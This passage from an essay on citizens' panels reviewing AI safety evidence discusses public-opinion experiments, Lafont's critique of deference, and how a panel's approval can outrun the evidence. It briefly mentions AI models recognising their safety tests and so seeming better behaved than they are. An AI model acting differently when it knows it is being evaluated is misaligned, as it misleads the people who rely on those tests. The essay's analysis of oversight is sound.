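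Smaller experiments suggest that a panel's effect on public opinion depends on the subject. Boulianne (2017), in *Mini-publics and public opinion*, ran two telephone surveys of 400 people each. Hearing about a panel changed support for some policies but not for others. In both surveys, people who heard about the panel felt more able to influence politics.

People may also approve of a panel's advice without wanting to be bound by it. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger asked people in the United States, Ireland and Finland to choose between hypothetical panels with different features. Respondents found panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power of their own. They also wanted safeguards, such as many members or a large majority for any recommendation. Support for powerful panels was highest among people who had served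 on a panel and among those who trusted their fellow citizens but not politicians.

These preferences make it hard to justify a panel that could block an AI release by itself. The public would probably find it easier to accept a panel whose finding triggered a fixed delay, during which a regulator had to respond.

### When the government ignores the panel

Sponsors often reject what a panel recommends. Germann and colleagues cite a count showing that the French government rejected 53 per cent of the climate convention's proposals and weakened or otherwise changed another 37 per cent. In the Irish experiment, overruling the panel removed most of the benefit of having one, but people still thought the process slightly fairer than one without a panel.

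A Belgian experiment had less favourable results. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2026), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, surveyed 3,102 people and found that a panel tended to increase political support when the government adopted all its recommendations. When the government adopted none, support was lower than if there had been no panel. The Irish participants judged the fairness of a decision they had lost, whereas the Belgians reported their support for the political system more broadly. Irish people also knew from experience that some assemblies get results and some don't, which may have made them less disappointed.

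The Belgian result is the one a regulator should plan for before convening an AI panel. If the panel reports that a developer hasn't shown how its model behaves outside tests, and the regulator approves the release a week later without explanation, the public may trust the regulator less than if it had consulted nobody. A regulator that foresees this might avoid panels, or ask them only questions to which it can accept any answer.

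The regulator would do better to promise something it can deliver even if it disagrees, such as a published answer to each finding before the release. None of these experiments tested whether a good explanation repairs the damage. Handing the final decision to voters might not repair it. Irish participants reacted about the same whether parliament or a referendum had overruled the panel, although they thought referendums fairer in general. The referendum that South Australia's premier promised after the nuclear jury's refusal might therefore have seemed fair to most people and still left the jury's supporters feeling ignored.

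### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that it often isn't good for the public to follow a panel's judgement, though everything so far has assumed that it is. She is answering critics of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, where she objects to democratic reforms that bypass the slow work of persuading the public.

She argues that self-government requires citizens to be able to regard the laws they must obey as their own. Since they didn't personally choose those laws, they need a chance to understand the reasons for them and to challenge them. Rule by experts takes away that chance, even if the experts rule well. So does a panel that decides for everyone else, because people outside it haven't heard what the members heard. They must accept the verdict without being able to judge it, which she calls blind deference.

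Supporters answer that the members are ordinary citizens. Lafont replies that this stops being true as the panel does its work, because the members learn, argue and often change their minds, and by the end they hold views that most of the public doesn't share. For example, Warren and Gastil praise the British Columbia assembly for turning 170 lay people into relative experts, but those ten months of work also made the members less like the voters who wanted advice from "people like us".

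The problem is clearest when the panel is divided. Suppose 28 of 40 members accept a certain risk from a new AI model and 12 don't. A woman who hasn't studied the matter knows that the panel matches the population, but she can't tell from this whether she would have joined the 28 or the 12. If she defers to the majority, she may be deferring to people whose values she would reject, as she might if she deferred to a committee of professors.

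If 40 people now understand evaluation awareness and everyone else merely accepts their conclusion, the public is also no better able to notice when the next panel gets it wrong. Lafont therefore prefers "participatory" uses of panels, which contribute to public debate, to "empowered" uses, in which a panel's decision replaces the public's.

*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* makes a related criticism, that legitimacy depends on citizens actively demanding reasons from those in power, and that panels can serve the authorities in ways that weaken this demand. This could happen with AI. If a journalist asked a company why its model recognises so many of its safety tests, a spokesman could cite the endorsement of an independent panel of citizens that had reviewed the evidence, without giving a reason.

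### How well the replies work for alignment evidence

Warren and Gastil would dispute that deference has to be blind. Deciding whom to trust is a judgement people can make well or badly, depending on what they know about the panel. Trusting a panel also frees their limited time for matters on which they trust nobody. This reply is especially persuasive for alignment evidence, because most people can't inspect a model's test records even if they want to. Without a panel, they defer to the company, the regulator or whichever commentator they follow. A panel with no stake in the product may well be a better choice, although Lafont could fairly answer that people who choose better whom to defer to still aren't governing themselves.

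Defenders can also value the panel for the reasons it gives. Oregon's voters receive findings and arguments from both sides, and can reject them after weighing them against their own values. This answers much of the objection when the dispute is about values. If the panel explains that it rejected a 1 in 10,000 risk because the victims would include people who never used the product, anyone can decide whether that reason is convincing.

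Publishing a panel's reasons helps less with the technical part of the evidence. A reader could follow the argument that a model might seem better behaved only because it recognised more of its tests. But the reader would still have to trust that recognition had risen, as would the panel's members, who heard it from a witness. At best, published reasons let outsiders check whether the conclusion follows from the reported facts. Outsiders could then catch a company that boasted of few failures after measuring the wrong thing, but not one whose measurements were false.

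Other defenders would make the panel one check among several. If a citizen sees that the panel, an outside evaluator and a hostile journalist all reached the same view, her deference is at least partly informed. But as with Goldman's guru and his followers, the agreement would add little if all three had relied on the developer's system card, and much more if the evaluator had run its own tests and the journalist had interviewed a former employee.

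Lafont prefers panels that prompt a wider debate. They fit her idea of democracy best, but such a debate is hard to start about AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered American voters, in which voters of both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll was commissioned by a group founded by a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and the contrast with billionaires probably encouraged that answer. In the same poll, AI came last in a list of 13 issues that voters cared about, so people who want a say in principle may still ignore a debate when it begins.

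Open invitations to comment on AI policy have attracted few people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations by three governments. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The American figure is about one for every million inhabitants. In Colombia, more than half of the responses came from academics. None of the governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had responded to what people told them, so the low numbers don't prove that the public is uninterested. Still, a panel's report on a government website would probably attract no more attention than these consultations did, while a page in every letterbox, as in Oregon, might attract more.

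A country could reasonably spend a year debating how much catastrophic risk to accept, and a panel's report would be a good way to start that debate. A debate over one model's tests would probably still be going on after the model had been replaced. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest on the question of acceptable risk, where the public can take part and has the best claim to do so. Some deference on the technical evidence is unavoidable, so it is more useful to ask how to keep it from becoming excessive.

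### When approval earns more trust than the evidence deserves

The participants in the Irish experiment read that a panel of randomly chosen citizens had heard experts and discussed the issue at length. They didn't know who had picked the experts or what the briefing had left out, but the panel still made the decision seem fairer to them. A badly briefed panel would presumably have had the same effect. The Living Library's finding that details of a panel's design don't raise trust is also worrying, because an organiser who spends money on better witnesses may not gain any public approval.

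This is how perceived legitimacy can exceed normative legitimacy even if nobody lies. In the earlier example, a panel of 25 whose briefing is misleading one time in five is right about 71 per cent of the time. If that panel judged 100 AI systems, half of them unsafe, it would approve about 50, including 14 or 15 unsafe ones, and all 50 would carry the same "Approved by a citizens' panel" label.

A company could make this worse by choosing which verdicts the public hears about. Suppose it convened three panels on an unsafe system, each with a separately prepared briefing and a 29 per cent chance of approving the system by mistake. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.71³). The company could then publicise a panel that approved and describe the others as pilots. Medical researchers face a similar temptation with drug trials,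 and one remedy is to register every trial before it starts. A regulator could similarly consider only panels whose question, sponsor and date were made public in advance.

People also tend to treat approval of one claim as approval of another. A panel might find only that a company followed its own rules, and the headline would read "Citizens say AI model is safe". Organisers and campaigners summarised the British report on plant biotechnology in opposite ways, which shows how easily this can happen.

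Organisers can reduce the danger by adapting the Oregon page. An AI panel's summary could give the members' vote on each part of the safety claim, the best argument from those who disagreed, and a list of facts that the panel took from witnesses and couldn't check. It should also name the exact version of the model, so that nobody could use the panel's approval to sell a later version.

The organisers could also test the page on the public before publishing it. If a few hundred people read the draft and a third of them concluded that the panel had found the model safe, when it had found only that the tests were honestly reported, the organisers would need to rewrite it. They could then give half the readers a version saying that independent evaluators had repeated the company's tests, and the other half a version saying that nobody had. If both groups trusted the model equally, they would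 be responding to the panel's approval rather than the strength of the evidence.
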